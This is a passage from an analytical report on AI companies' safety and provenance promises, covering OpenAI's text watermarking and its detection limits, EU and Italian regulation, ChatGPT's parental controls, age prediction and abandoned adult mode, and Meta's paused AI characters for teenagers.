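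The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's prompt. It recomputes r for every word in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). "Glad" contributes ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, whereas "happy" would have contributed only ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. If a person wrote the text, r is unrelated to the choice of words, and each word contributes 1 on average. The watermark favours words with a high r, so watermarked text scores higher. For choices with odds of 0.7 to 0.3, the average is about 1.45.

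That is a small difference, so the detector needs many words. Over 100 such choices, unmarked text scores about 100 and exceeds 125 only 1% of the time, while marked text averages 145. Over 25 choices, the 1% threshold is 38 but marked text averages only 36, so the detector would miss more than half of it. The watermark also can't influence a word when the model's next word is certain, so that word adds 1 to the score on average, as in unmarked text. Mathematics and computer code contain many such words.

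OpenAI has not confirmed that the tool it held back was the same as Aaronson's published scheme. The two are probably closely related, since he devised the scheme while working at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

On the day the Journal's article appeared, OpenAI updated its May 2024 post to give its reasons. It said it had put images and sound first because they are widely thought to present higher risks. It described the text watermark as highly accurate, even against local changes such as paraphrasing. But users could weaken the watermark by translating the text, having another model rewrite it or, more simply, asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters.

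In Aaronson's scheme, the trick works because the number r depends on the preceding tokens, which included the special characters when the model generated the text. Once they are removed, the detector calculates different numbers and finds nothing unusual.

This is a good argument against relying on a watermark to catch a determined cheat or a propagandist. It is a weaker argument against releasing one, because OpenAI had been attaching C2PA metadata to its pictures since early 2024, although taking a screenshot is even easier and removes that metadata completely. Many students who paste ChatGPT's answer into an essay would not bother to disguise it.

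OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a non-native language. Classifiers have a different known fault. Dao and colleagues note that classifiers flagged essays by non-native English writers far more often than essays by native ones. A watermark detector has no comparable reason to mistake a non-native writer's own prose for AI. It would correctly detect that the writer had used ChatGPT, perhaps only to fix the grammar, and a teacher might then treat this as cheating. That would harm the writer, but the harm would come from the teacher's rule, which schools could change.

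The last concern was that even a low rate of false positives (human texts flagged by mistake) adds up when people check a lot of text. At one error per thousand, checking ten million essays would produce ten thousand false accusations. OpenAI was therefore also studying signed metadata for text, which would produce no false positives, though it said that work was at an early stage.

OpenAI's stated reasons did not include the risk of losing users. They are serious enough to justify caution, but they don't rule out the commercial motive that the survey suggests. That motive should have weakened by late 2024, when Google was already using a text watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot, but OpenAI still waited until the law required it to act.

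### Article 50 and the October launch

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* describes a transition period that gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

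The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June to help companies comply. One part is for providers and another is for those who use the tools, who must, for instance, visibly label deepfakes (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). OpenAI backed the code a day later. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) listed existing provenance tools only for images.

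On 31 July, two days before Article 50 took effect, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) said the company was working to extend its measures to text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". This promise had no date. Anthropic's help page, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), was more specific, saying that Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August would mark their output from the first day.

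OpenAI followed up 66 days later, on 5 October, when *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) introduced a watermark called textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would get marked text in the EU "over the coming weeks". API customers anywhere could switch the watermark on immediately, but OpenAI declined to make it a global default. By late November, OpenAI's help page described the watermark as part of ChatGPT's output in the EU, so the company kept its promise for ChatGPT on any fair reading of "weeks".

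This launch came more than three years after the first text watermark was reportedly ready. The gap doesn't count as slippage, because OpenAI had made no promise. It does suggest that a legal duty binding every competitor influenced the company more than four-to-one public support had. ChatGPT now marks text by default for users in Europe but not for those in the United States.

### What textGrain does differently

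In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so someone who asks the same question twice can get the same answer, which is a nuisance in a chatbot. OpenAI designed textGrain to keep more variety.

At each step, textGrain prepares several altered versions of the model's probabilities, each favouring different words, whose average equals the original. In the earlier example, one version might give "happy" 0.9 and "glad" 0.1, and another might give each 0.5, which average to the original 0.7 and 0.3. The key determines which version applies, and the software makes a fresh random draw from it. The detector checks whether the text uses the favoured words more often than chance would explain. A setting limits how much of the randomness in word choice the key can remove, so OpenAI can trade variety against detectability.

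textGrain's added variety makes its watermark harder to detect after heavy editing. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) proved this for long texts in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. They assumed that, in a text of n tokens, the share of tokens that still carry the watermark shrinks as n^(−a) and the language model's uncertainty about each token shrinks as n^(−b). Aaronson's scheme remains detectable if 2a + b is less than 1, while textGrain with a fixed number of altered versions requires 2a + 2b to be less than 1. If b is 0.2 and the text has 10,000 tokens, Aaronson's watermark could remain detectable until only about 2.5% of the tokens still carried it, and textGrain's until about 6.3% did. These percentages ignore constant factors, so they only illustrate the gap. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains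 detectable in a case where textGrain does not, so variety doesn't have to weaken detection this much.

OpenAI has little reason to limit the watermark to Europe on quality grounds. It found no measurable loss on the benchmarks it uses for its Astra model, and in earlier ChatGPT tests the watermark did not change how often users gave an answer a thumbs-down. It also calls the effect on speed negligible.

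### How often the detector is right

OpenAI reported that, at a false positive rate of 1%, its detector recognised about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and about 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics. The EU's code takes account of such limits by not requiring watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens.

Detection also depends on the language. OpenAI translated 500 English prompts into the other 23 official EU languages and compared detection rates. Detection was highest in Spanish, at 69.0%, and lowest in Romanian, at 42.2%. OpenAI could improve detection in the languages below 60% by strengthening the watermark, but that would remove some of the variety that textGrain was designed to protect.

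Editing does the most damage. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% after changes to a quarter of the words. This is plausible given how the watermark works. According to Dao and colleagues, textGrain derives its secret numbers from the four preceding tokens, so the detector can read a token correctly only if that token and the four before it are intact. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that five in a row survive is 0.75^5, or about 24%, so the edit removes about three quarters of the signal.

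The 1% false positive rate may not hold for the particular key a company uses. Watermark designers often prove that such a rate holds on average over all possible keys, but a company uses one key for everything. Dao and colleagues describe a scheme in which nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a company that draws the tenth key gets a false positive rate ten times higher than advertised. The researchers also rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report and tried 1,000 keys on 12 collections of text. On the worst collection, 4.5% of the keys had a false positive rate above 1.5%, and some were above 2%.

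Google's SynthID-Text did much worse in one test by Dao and colleagues. Its detector learns its threshold from samples of unmarked text. When they set the threshold using ordinary web pages, then with an average key the detector flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code as watermarked. They had no access to the detectors the companies run, which may behave differently.

They also propose fixing schemes like textGrain by requiring far stronger evidence before flagging a text. To guarantee an overall false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would apply a threshold of 0.0025%. In their tests on 1,000-token passages, textGrain's detection rate stayed at 99.9%, though short passages became harder to recognise. This partly answers OpenAI's 2024 concern about the number of false accusations. A company can make them very rare if it accepts that the detector will be of little use on short texts.

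### Who may check a text

Anyone can check a picture for OpenAI's signals, but OpenAI restricts the text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. The first partners include John Thickstun of Cornell University, Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies. API customers who use textGrain do not get access to the detector either. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives as a reason for the restriction.

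Its own numbers support some restriction on access to the detector. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, each 200 tokens long. At 80% detection and a 1% false positive rate, the detector would flag 80 of the ChatGPT essays and 9 of the 900 honest ones, so about one accusation in ten would be false. If the cheats changed a quarter of the words and detection fell to 17%, the detector would flag 17 ChatGPT essays and the same 9 honest ones, so about one accusation in three would be false. A public detector would also let people keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared.

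But the restriction means that the teachers and editors who wanted such a tool in 2023 still can't use it to read the watermark in a text. OpenAI could offer them a version that accepts only long passages and applies the stricter threshold, which would avoid most false accusations.

OpenAI has said it plans to release textGrain as open-source software, but it gave no date. Google has already open-sourced SynthID-Text, and Meta has published the code for its own text watermark.

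## Parental controls, age prediction and adult mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI first added age checks to ChatGPT because a European regulator ordered it to, just as it added a text watermark when European law required one. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, which made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI required parental consent for users aged 13 to 18 but did not check users' ages at registration.

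### What Italy asked for

Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, published on 12 April, lists the regulator's conditions for lifting the ban, including two kinds of age check. OpenAI had to immediately start asking Italian users whether they were adults and turn away those who said they were not. It also had to submit a plan for an age verification system by 31 May and have the system running by 30 September 2023. This system had to keep out children under 13 and older minors without parental consent.

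ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, when OpenAI said it had met the regulator's demands (Chan, 2023). The age check at the time relied on what users typed, so it stopped only children who gave their real age.

For the stronger check, OpenAI hired Yoti, an age verification company. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) describes a three-layer system: software that estimates age from a selfie, a scan of an identity document, and a credit card. OpenAI gave the Garante its contract with Yoti and its assessment of the privacy risks. On 6 October, a week after the deadline, the Garante was still requesting information about the system.

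### The fine and the appeal

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December. The fine was 1.58% of the company's 2023 worldwide turnover. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

The Garante's finding on age checks covered only the period up to 30 March 2023, before it had asked OpenAI for anything, so the fine was not a penalty for missing the September deadline. The Garante did punish OpenAI for failing to meet a different condition, which was to run a public information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with the content agreed in advance. OpenAI planned a campaign online and in two newspapers without that agreement, and the Garante judged it far too small.

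On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, which concerned jurisdiction. Under EU data protection law, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it is based. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland, as other European regulators had done with their cases.

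So nobody has ruled on whether ChatGPT's lack of age checks was lawful. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. But the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue, in an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, that Ireland may have no power over conduct that predates the subsidiary's recognition, in which case no authority could judge it. The Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

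The ban had more effect than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age verification system, all within weeks. That overstates the age check, since OpenAI only needed users to declare their age in order to reopen. But the broader argument is persuasive. OpenAI changed its product within a month when it risked losing a national market, while the fine came 20 months later and was overturned.

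### Four promises in six weeks

In 2025, the pressure on OpenAI came from bereaved families. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April, and his parents sued the company in August. They said ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods in his last months, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025). By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

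Between 2 September and 14 October 2025, OpenAI promised or restated plans for three safeguards and one relaxation of its rules.

| Promise | Announced | Promised date | Delivered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | 2 September 2025 | "Within the next month" | 29 September 2025 | Kept on time, apart from a switch for chat history |
| Trusted contacts | Restated 2 September 2025 | None | From 7 May 2026 | Kept, with no date to miss |
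| Age prediction | 16 September 2025 | None, then "over the coming months" | From 20 January 2026, later in the EU | Kept, with no date to miss |
| Adult mode | 14 October 2025 | December 2025, then the first quarter of 2026 | Not delivered | Withdrawn |

OpenAI released the parental controls after 27 days. Its post *Building towards age prediction* (16 September 2025) had repeated the deadline and added hours during which a teenager could not use ChatGPT, which OpenAI delivered as "quiet hours". The post also repeated the promise of a chat history switch, which was missing at launch. Under a strict application of the definitions, the parental controls promise would count as kept in part.

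On 16 September, OpenAI said it might involve the police in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent. When it released the parental controls, it was still working out how and when to do so.

### How the controls work, and whom they miss

A parent and teenager link their accounts when one accepts an invitation from the other. ChatGPT then automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals for the teenager. Only the parent can switch these protections off. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent if they do.

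OpenAI has since added two features to the controls, according to a 13 July 2026 update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch post. Parents now receive an alert if OpenAI bans their child's account for violent activity, and they can turn on Study Mode, which guides a student through a problem step by step.

A weakness of the controls is that both the parent and the teenager have to take part. A teenager who is hiding something from their parents has little reason to accept an invitation, and many parents will never send one. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, helped OpenAI develop the controls, but wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that such controls fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. It based this mainly on experience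 with social media.

### Age prediction

Age prediction was meant to reach teenagers whom parental controls miss. OpenAI began releasing it on 20 January 2026, 126 days after announcing it. OpenAI had set no release date, so the feature was not late, but the company had said on 2 September 2025 that it would try to launch as many of its planned improvements as possible that year.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the process:

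1. Software examines the age that the user stated, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes over time.
2. From these signals it estimates whether the user is probably under 18.
3. If so, ChatGPT applies restrictions on gore, risky challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, depictions of self-harm, and content promoting extreme dieting.
4. An adult whom the software has misjudged can take a selfie, which the identity company Persona uses to confirm their age.

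OpenAI says the system applies the safer settings when it can't confidently predict a user's age. In September, the company had promised both this default and a way for adults to prove their age, and it delivered both.

Age prediction was to reach the EU "in the coming weeks", but OpenAI gave no exact date. OpenAI did not exclude Europe when it launched a teenage version of ChatGPT in August, which suggests that age prediction was working there by then, but an EU launch date would be better evidence.

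### The trusted contact, eight months later

Parental alerts don't cover adults in crisis. In its post of 2 September 2025, OpenAI listed "enabling connections to trusted contacts" as one of four areas of work on helping people in distress. Its 120-day plan ran until 31 December, but the company warned that some parts would take longer.

OpenAI began releasing Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026, about eight months after the September post and four months after the 120 days ended. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives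 a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour.

OpenAI could have announced in January that the feature would not be ready until spring. The delay itself is easy to defend, because a wrong alert could reveal something very private to a friend or employer, and OpenAI consulted clinicians and the American Psychological Association on the design.

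### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined much of this work in ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of the ordinary chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI places people in it automatically if they state an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reported that the worldwide release would take about two weeks.

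Its rules cover more than the earlier filters did. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. When a student seems to be avoiding the work of an assignment, it should steer them towards Study Mode. Parents with linked accounts can also receive alerts related to eating disorders.

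Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the aim was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls." Ortutay (2026) also reports in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* that OpenAI still estimates users' ages without verifying them, an approach similar to Meta's for teenagers on Instagram. A 15-year-old who claims to be 25, and whose habits the software classifies as adult, will get the adult chatbot.

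### What independent testers found

A safeguard can ship by the promised date and still fail to protect users. Common Sense Media has repeatedly tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers and rated them poorly.

On 23 October 2025, less than a month after the parental controls launched, Common Sense Media (2025) credited ChatGPT with better guardrails but rated it "High Risk" and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice. In November it rated ChatGPT's mental health support separately, as an "Unacceptable Risk".

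Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* compares the product of that name before and after its launch. From 13 July to 17 August 2026, testers used paid accounts, some registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, others registered to 17-year-olds without a link. They began a second round on 25 August. The comparison can show whether the launch changed the chatbot's behaviour, and it covers teenagers with and without parental supervision.

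The testers again concluded that the product posed an "unacceptable risk". Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported failures in five key areas. Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that three of OpenAI's claims would lead parents to expect the chatbot to tell them if their child was in trouble, avoid acting like the child's friend, and help with learning instead of doing the homework. He said the new version was not "acting that differently" from the old one in any of these respects.

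This is serious evidence, particularly because it comes from an organisation that had worked with OpenAI. Torney had called the parental controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch announcement. But testers deliberately look for failures, so a rating doesn't measure how often ordinary teenagers encounter them. The second round of testing also started a week into a two-week release, so some early results may reflect an unfinished product.

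The system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models now include the company's own tests of how the models handle sensitive conversations with under-18s. These tests can show whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Parents also need to know how often they receive an alert when they should, which depends on every step, from software to reviewers to messages.

### Adult mode, promised for December

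On 14 October 2025, four weeks after OpenAI had said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would relax ChatGPT's rules for adults in December and allow "erotica for verified adults". He wrote that OpenAI had restricted the chatbot heavily to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many others (Ekpotu, 2026, *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again*).

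Ekpotu describes a feature broader than the headlines suggested, which would also give adults who switched it on franker answers about medicine and relationships, darker fiction and fewer disclaimers. Illegal content, harmful content about minors and anything non-consensual would still be forbidden.

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. Altman had declared a "code red" and moved staff to improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, Ekpotu reports, and the delay also gave OpenAI more time to work on age checks. An OpenAI executive then gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new date. In early March, a spokesperson said the company was postponing the feature again to focus on work that mattered to more users. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* noted that OpenAI gave no new date this time.

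On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company told the newspaper that it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also describes a technical obstacle. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers used data that contained it, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

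On 6 September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests. By then the feature was about eight months late, measured from the end of December 2025. OpenAI has left open the possibility of releasing it but no longer says that it will, so the promise counts as withdrawn. OpenAI explained each change of plan, which it never did for Media Manager.

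### What an error rate of 12% means

Adult mode depended on software that could tell adults from minors, and OpenAI's own tests measured how often it failed. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10%, which it interprets as meaning that the system could misclassify one user in ten. Another reported figure is that the software classed about 12% of minors as adults.

The second figure is more informative because judging a safeguard for children requires knowing its error rate among children. If a tenth of all users were minors, a program that classified everyone as an adult would be wrong about only 10% of users but would let every minor through.

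At 12%, the calculation is simple:

1,000,000 minors × 0.12 = 120,000 minors treated as adults

OpenAI can reduce that number by making the software more suspicious, but it will then restrict more adults. The software produces something like a probability p that a user is under 18, and OpenAI has to choose how high p must be before ChatGPT applies the teenage settings. Let M be the harm of giving a minor the adult version and A the harm of restricting an adult. Restricting the account does less harm on average when

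p × M > (1 − p) × A, which means p > A / (A + M)

If wrongly admitting a minor is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, ChatGPT should restrict anyone with at least a 10% chance of being under 18. Adding erotica to the adult version makes wrongly admitting a minor worse. If it becomes 19 times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, the threshold falls to 5%, and adults with an estimated 5% to 10% chance of being under 18 also lose access.

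The numbers of people affected can differ greatly. The table below assumes 1,000,000 minors and 9,000,000 adults. Only the 12% rate comes from reported tests, and the other rates are assumptions.

| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12%, or 120,000 | 3%, or 270,000 |
| Strict | 4%, or 40,000 | 10%, or 900,000 |

Moving from the lenient to the strict setting protects 80,000 more minors and restricts 630,000 more adults, or about eight adults for each minor. That trade-off may be reasonable if adults can quickly undo the mistake with a selfie, but some will not want to give a company a picture of their face to ask a chatbot about sex or medicine. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) points out that checks using faces or identity documents are more reliable but give companies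 very sensitive data. The centre also called for outside auditors to test OpenAI's age prediction.

Not all of the 120,000 misclassified minors would have seen erotica, since users had to turn adult mode on and many would never have looked for it. Ekpotu says users would also have had to verify their age in the settings, while The Next Web says OpenAI relied on age prediction in place of firm identity checks. If a second check had stopped nine out of ten of the misclassified minors, 12,000 could still have gained access. A selfie check might stop a smaller share of 17-year-olds, who look much like 18-year-olds.

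The same error weakens ChatGPT for Teens. If the error rate has not improved, about one in eight teenagers who claim to be adults may not get its protections, including those on self-harm.

### Was it right to drop adult mode?

Adults who wanted adult mode can complain that OpenAI promised them a choice and then withdrew it. Altman had conceded that the existing rules made ChatGPT worse for many people who needed no protection. OpenAI still said it believed in "treating adults like adults" when it postponed the feature in March 2026. Errors in age prediction are a poor reason to refuse adults who have proved their age with an identity document.

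OpenAI's advisers warned that explicit conversations could lead users, including adults, into unhealthy emotional attachments and seriously harm their mental health. One adviser described the danger as a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Next Web. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and some investors saw little profit in it compared with the risk to the company's reputation.

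The advisers were probably right about erotica. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over users who had confided in ChatGPT before they died, and it had no long-term research on how sexual conversations with a chatbot affect people who are lonely or unwell. The investors reached the same conclusion for less admirable reasons. But these objections apply only weakly to frank medical answers and dark fiction, which OpenAI could have offered separately to verified adults.

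The December 2025 date Altman gave for adult mode was harder to justify than the retreat. When he promised it, OpenAI had not yet released age prediction or said when it would, and four weeks earlier it had warned that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict a user's age.

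## Meta's parental controls for AI characters

Three days after Altman promised adult mode, Meta, which owns Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, announced parental controls for its AI characters. These are chatbots with their own personalities, separate from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Before releasing the controls, Meta decided to take the characters away from teenagers. Teenagers are probably safer as a result, but their parents still don't have most of what Meta promised.

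### The internal rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta policy document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages that allowed this. About two weeks later, it announced that, as an interim measure, it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would let teenagers use only some of its AI characters.

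In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how chatbots from Meta and five other companies affect children and teenagers. *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry* (Parisi, 2025) links the October controls to that inquiry. Meta promised the controls while the inquiry was under way, but the timing doesn't prove that the inquiry caused the promise.

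### What Meta promised in October 2025

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the announcement on 17 October. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, listed three things that parents would be able to do:

- turn off their teenager's one-to-one chats with AI characters entirely
- block particular characters and leave the rest available
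- see which topics their teenager was discussing with the characters and with Meta AI

The controls would start to appear on Instagram "early next year", first in English in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI itself (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). They would see only a summary of topics, not the conversations themselves.

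Parents could already see whether their teenager was chatting with AI characters, and could limit total time on the app to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta said it also let teenagers use only a small group of characters that kept to subjects such as education, sports and hobbies.

The announcement was unclear about whether the controls were available yet. Its opening summary says "we're introducing" them, which a parent reading quickly could take to mean that they were ready, but further down Mosseri and Wang call them "the updates we plan to make". Magid (2025), in *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, a summary for the online-safety group ConnectSafely, told parents more clearly that they would have the controls "soon". In January, Meta referred to the controls as "our promise", which removed any doubt that it had committed to them.

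Meta also revised the October text in April 2026, after an agreement with the MPA, the American film industry's association, about comparing Meta's content settings to film ratings. Meta added a note that the MPA does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram. The revision doesn't seem to have changed the parental controls, but it shows why anyone recording a promise should save a copy the same day.

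### The suspension in January 2026

On 23 January 2026, 14 weeks after the announcement, Meta added a notice to the top of the same page saying it was building a new version of its AI characters and "temporarily pausing" teenagers' access to the existing ones worldwide, starting "in the coming weeks". The pause covered users who had given a teenager's date of birth, and those who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction software classified as teenagers. It did not affect adults' access to the characters or teenagers' access to Meta AI. The parental controls would come with the new version, for which Meta gave no date.

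Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge that Meta made the decision because it did not want to build the controls twice, once for the old characters and again for the new ones, in remarks republished by thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). "When that new iteration is available for teens, it will come with parental controls," she said. The feature that lets parents see topics discussed with Meta AI did not depend on the new characters, and Vogel said it was "coming soon", according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*.

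Vogel gave a sensible reason to postpone the controls, but it doesn't explain the suspension. Meta could have left the old characters available, as it had since October, while it built the new ones. The planned content limits didn't sound new either. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the teenage version would stick to topics like education, sport and hobbies. Meta had named the same three topics in October when describing the characters teenagers could already use.

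Meta may also have had legal reasons for the suspension, which protected teenagers whatever the motive. MediaPost's *Meta Pauses Teen Use Of AI Companions* noted that the company was about to go on trial in New Mexico over the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. The trial opened on 2 February, ten days after the notice. Meta has not linked the two, but a company that expects a jury to examine its treatment of children has an obvious interest in removing a risky product.

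### What parents have received

Meta has delivered one part of the promise by letting parents see which topics their teenager has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. It launched these parental controls worldwide on 5 October 2026, according to CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, confirms that parents do not see the conversations themselves, which matches what Meta offered a year earlier.

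Hutchinson describes an addition to the separate Meta AI app, so parents may have had the same view on Instagram before October. If "early next year" meant by the end of March 2026, this part was at most about six months late. The release was also worldwide, while Meta had named only four countries for the first stage.

In July, Meta announced alerts to parents when a teenager's conversations with its AI suggest a risk of suicide, a feature it had not promised in October. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) also lists expanded protections and emergency response features. OpenAI had released similar alerts in ChatGPT ten months earlier.

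By mid-July 2026, Meta had not said on its October page that teenagers could use the AI characters again, although it had updated the page for the MPA in April. It does not appear to have announced their return since then, or to have released the switch and the blocking tool. The pause, which Meta called temporary, has therefore lasted more than ten months without an end date.

### How to score a promise when the product is gone

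Parents who wanted to turn off AI characters now have that result without doing anything, so it would be odd to tell them that Meta broke its promise. It would also be odd to record the switch as delivered when nobody can use it.

Judged by safety alone, the suspension is better than the promised control. Suppose 1,000 teenagers have access to the characters and one parent in ten turns it off. The other 900 keep their access. If Meta instead suspends access for all teenagers but its software mistakes 5% of them for adults, 50 keep it. Both percentages are assumptions, but parental controls generally reach few families, as Common Sense Media argued about ChatGPT, so the suspension would block more teenagers under most realistic numbers. A teenager who passes as an adult would probably escape both measures.

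But the suspension does not give parents the choice Meta promised. A parent cannot, for example, let their child practise Spanish with one character and block the others. That loss is small, and it matters more that Meta can end the suspension whenever it likes, whereas a parent who had turned the characters off would expect them to stay off. Parents now depend on Meta to release the controls on the same day as the new characters.

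Slippage is also misleading in this case, because it treats a missing safeguard the same way whether or not anyone needed it. A second figure, which can be called exposure, corrects for this:

exposure = slippage − the time during which the product was unavailable

The table applies both measures to Meta's controls and to Media Manager, counting from the end of March in each case.

| Promise | Slippage by 5 December 2026 | Exposure | Status |
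|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: controls over AI characters | About 8 months | Little or none, if Meta completed the suspension by the end of March | Replaced |
| Meta: topics discussed with Meta AI | Up to 6 months | Up to 6 months | Kept, probably late |
| OpenAI: Media Manager | About 20 months | About 20 months | Silent |

The shorter delay therefore probably affected more families. Teenagers could talk to Meta AI throughout the spring and summer, so parents still waiting to see the topics lacked that safeguard for a product their children could use. Exposure is also an imperfect measure, because it leaves out teenagers whom Meta's software mistakes for adults.

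"Replaced" is the closest of the seven statuses for the character controls, because Meta did something else instead. Replacements are normally narrower than the original promise, but this one protects more teenagers. Calling it a broken promise would be unfair, and a company that feared the label might keep a risky product running and rush out a weak control to meet its date.

Scoring the promise as kept, on the other hand, would let a company announce controls, take credit for them, withdraw the product while courts and regulators were watching, and bring it back later without the controls. The entry should therefore stay open until Meta either restores teenagers' access or says it never will. If the characters return with all the promised controls on the first day, Meta will have kept its promise late, and the delay will have done little harm. If they return without the controls, Meta will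 have broken both the October promise and Vogel's statement in January. If Meta gives up on characters for teenagers, the promise will count as withdrawn, and hardly anyone will be worse off.

OpenAI's closure of Sora raised the same question. Removing a product can substitute for promised protections against it, but not for promised payments, and rights holders lost the share of revenue they had been promised.

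Outsiders could check the suspension fairly easily. Testers would register some accounts with a teenager's date of birth and others with an adult's, use the adult accounts as a 14-year-old would, and record which accounts could still open a character. The teenage accounts would show whether Meta had done what it announced, and the adult accounts would show how often its age prediction failed. Testers would need to repeat this on each app and in several countries, because Meta said the suspension applied everywhere.

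### What a court and a settlement require

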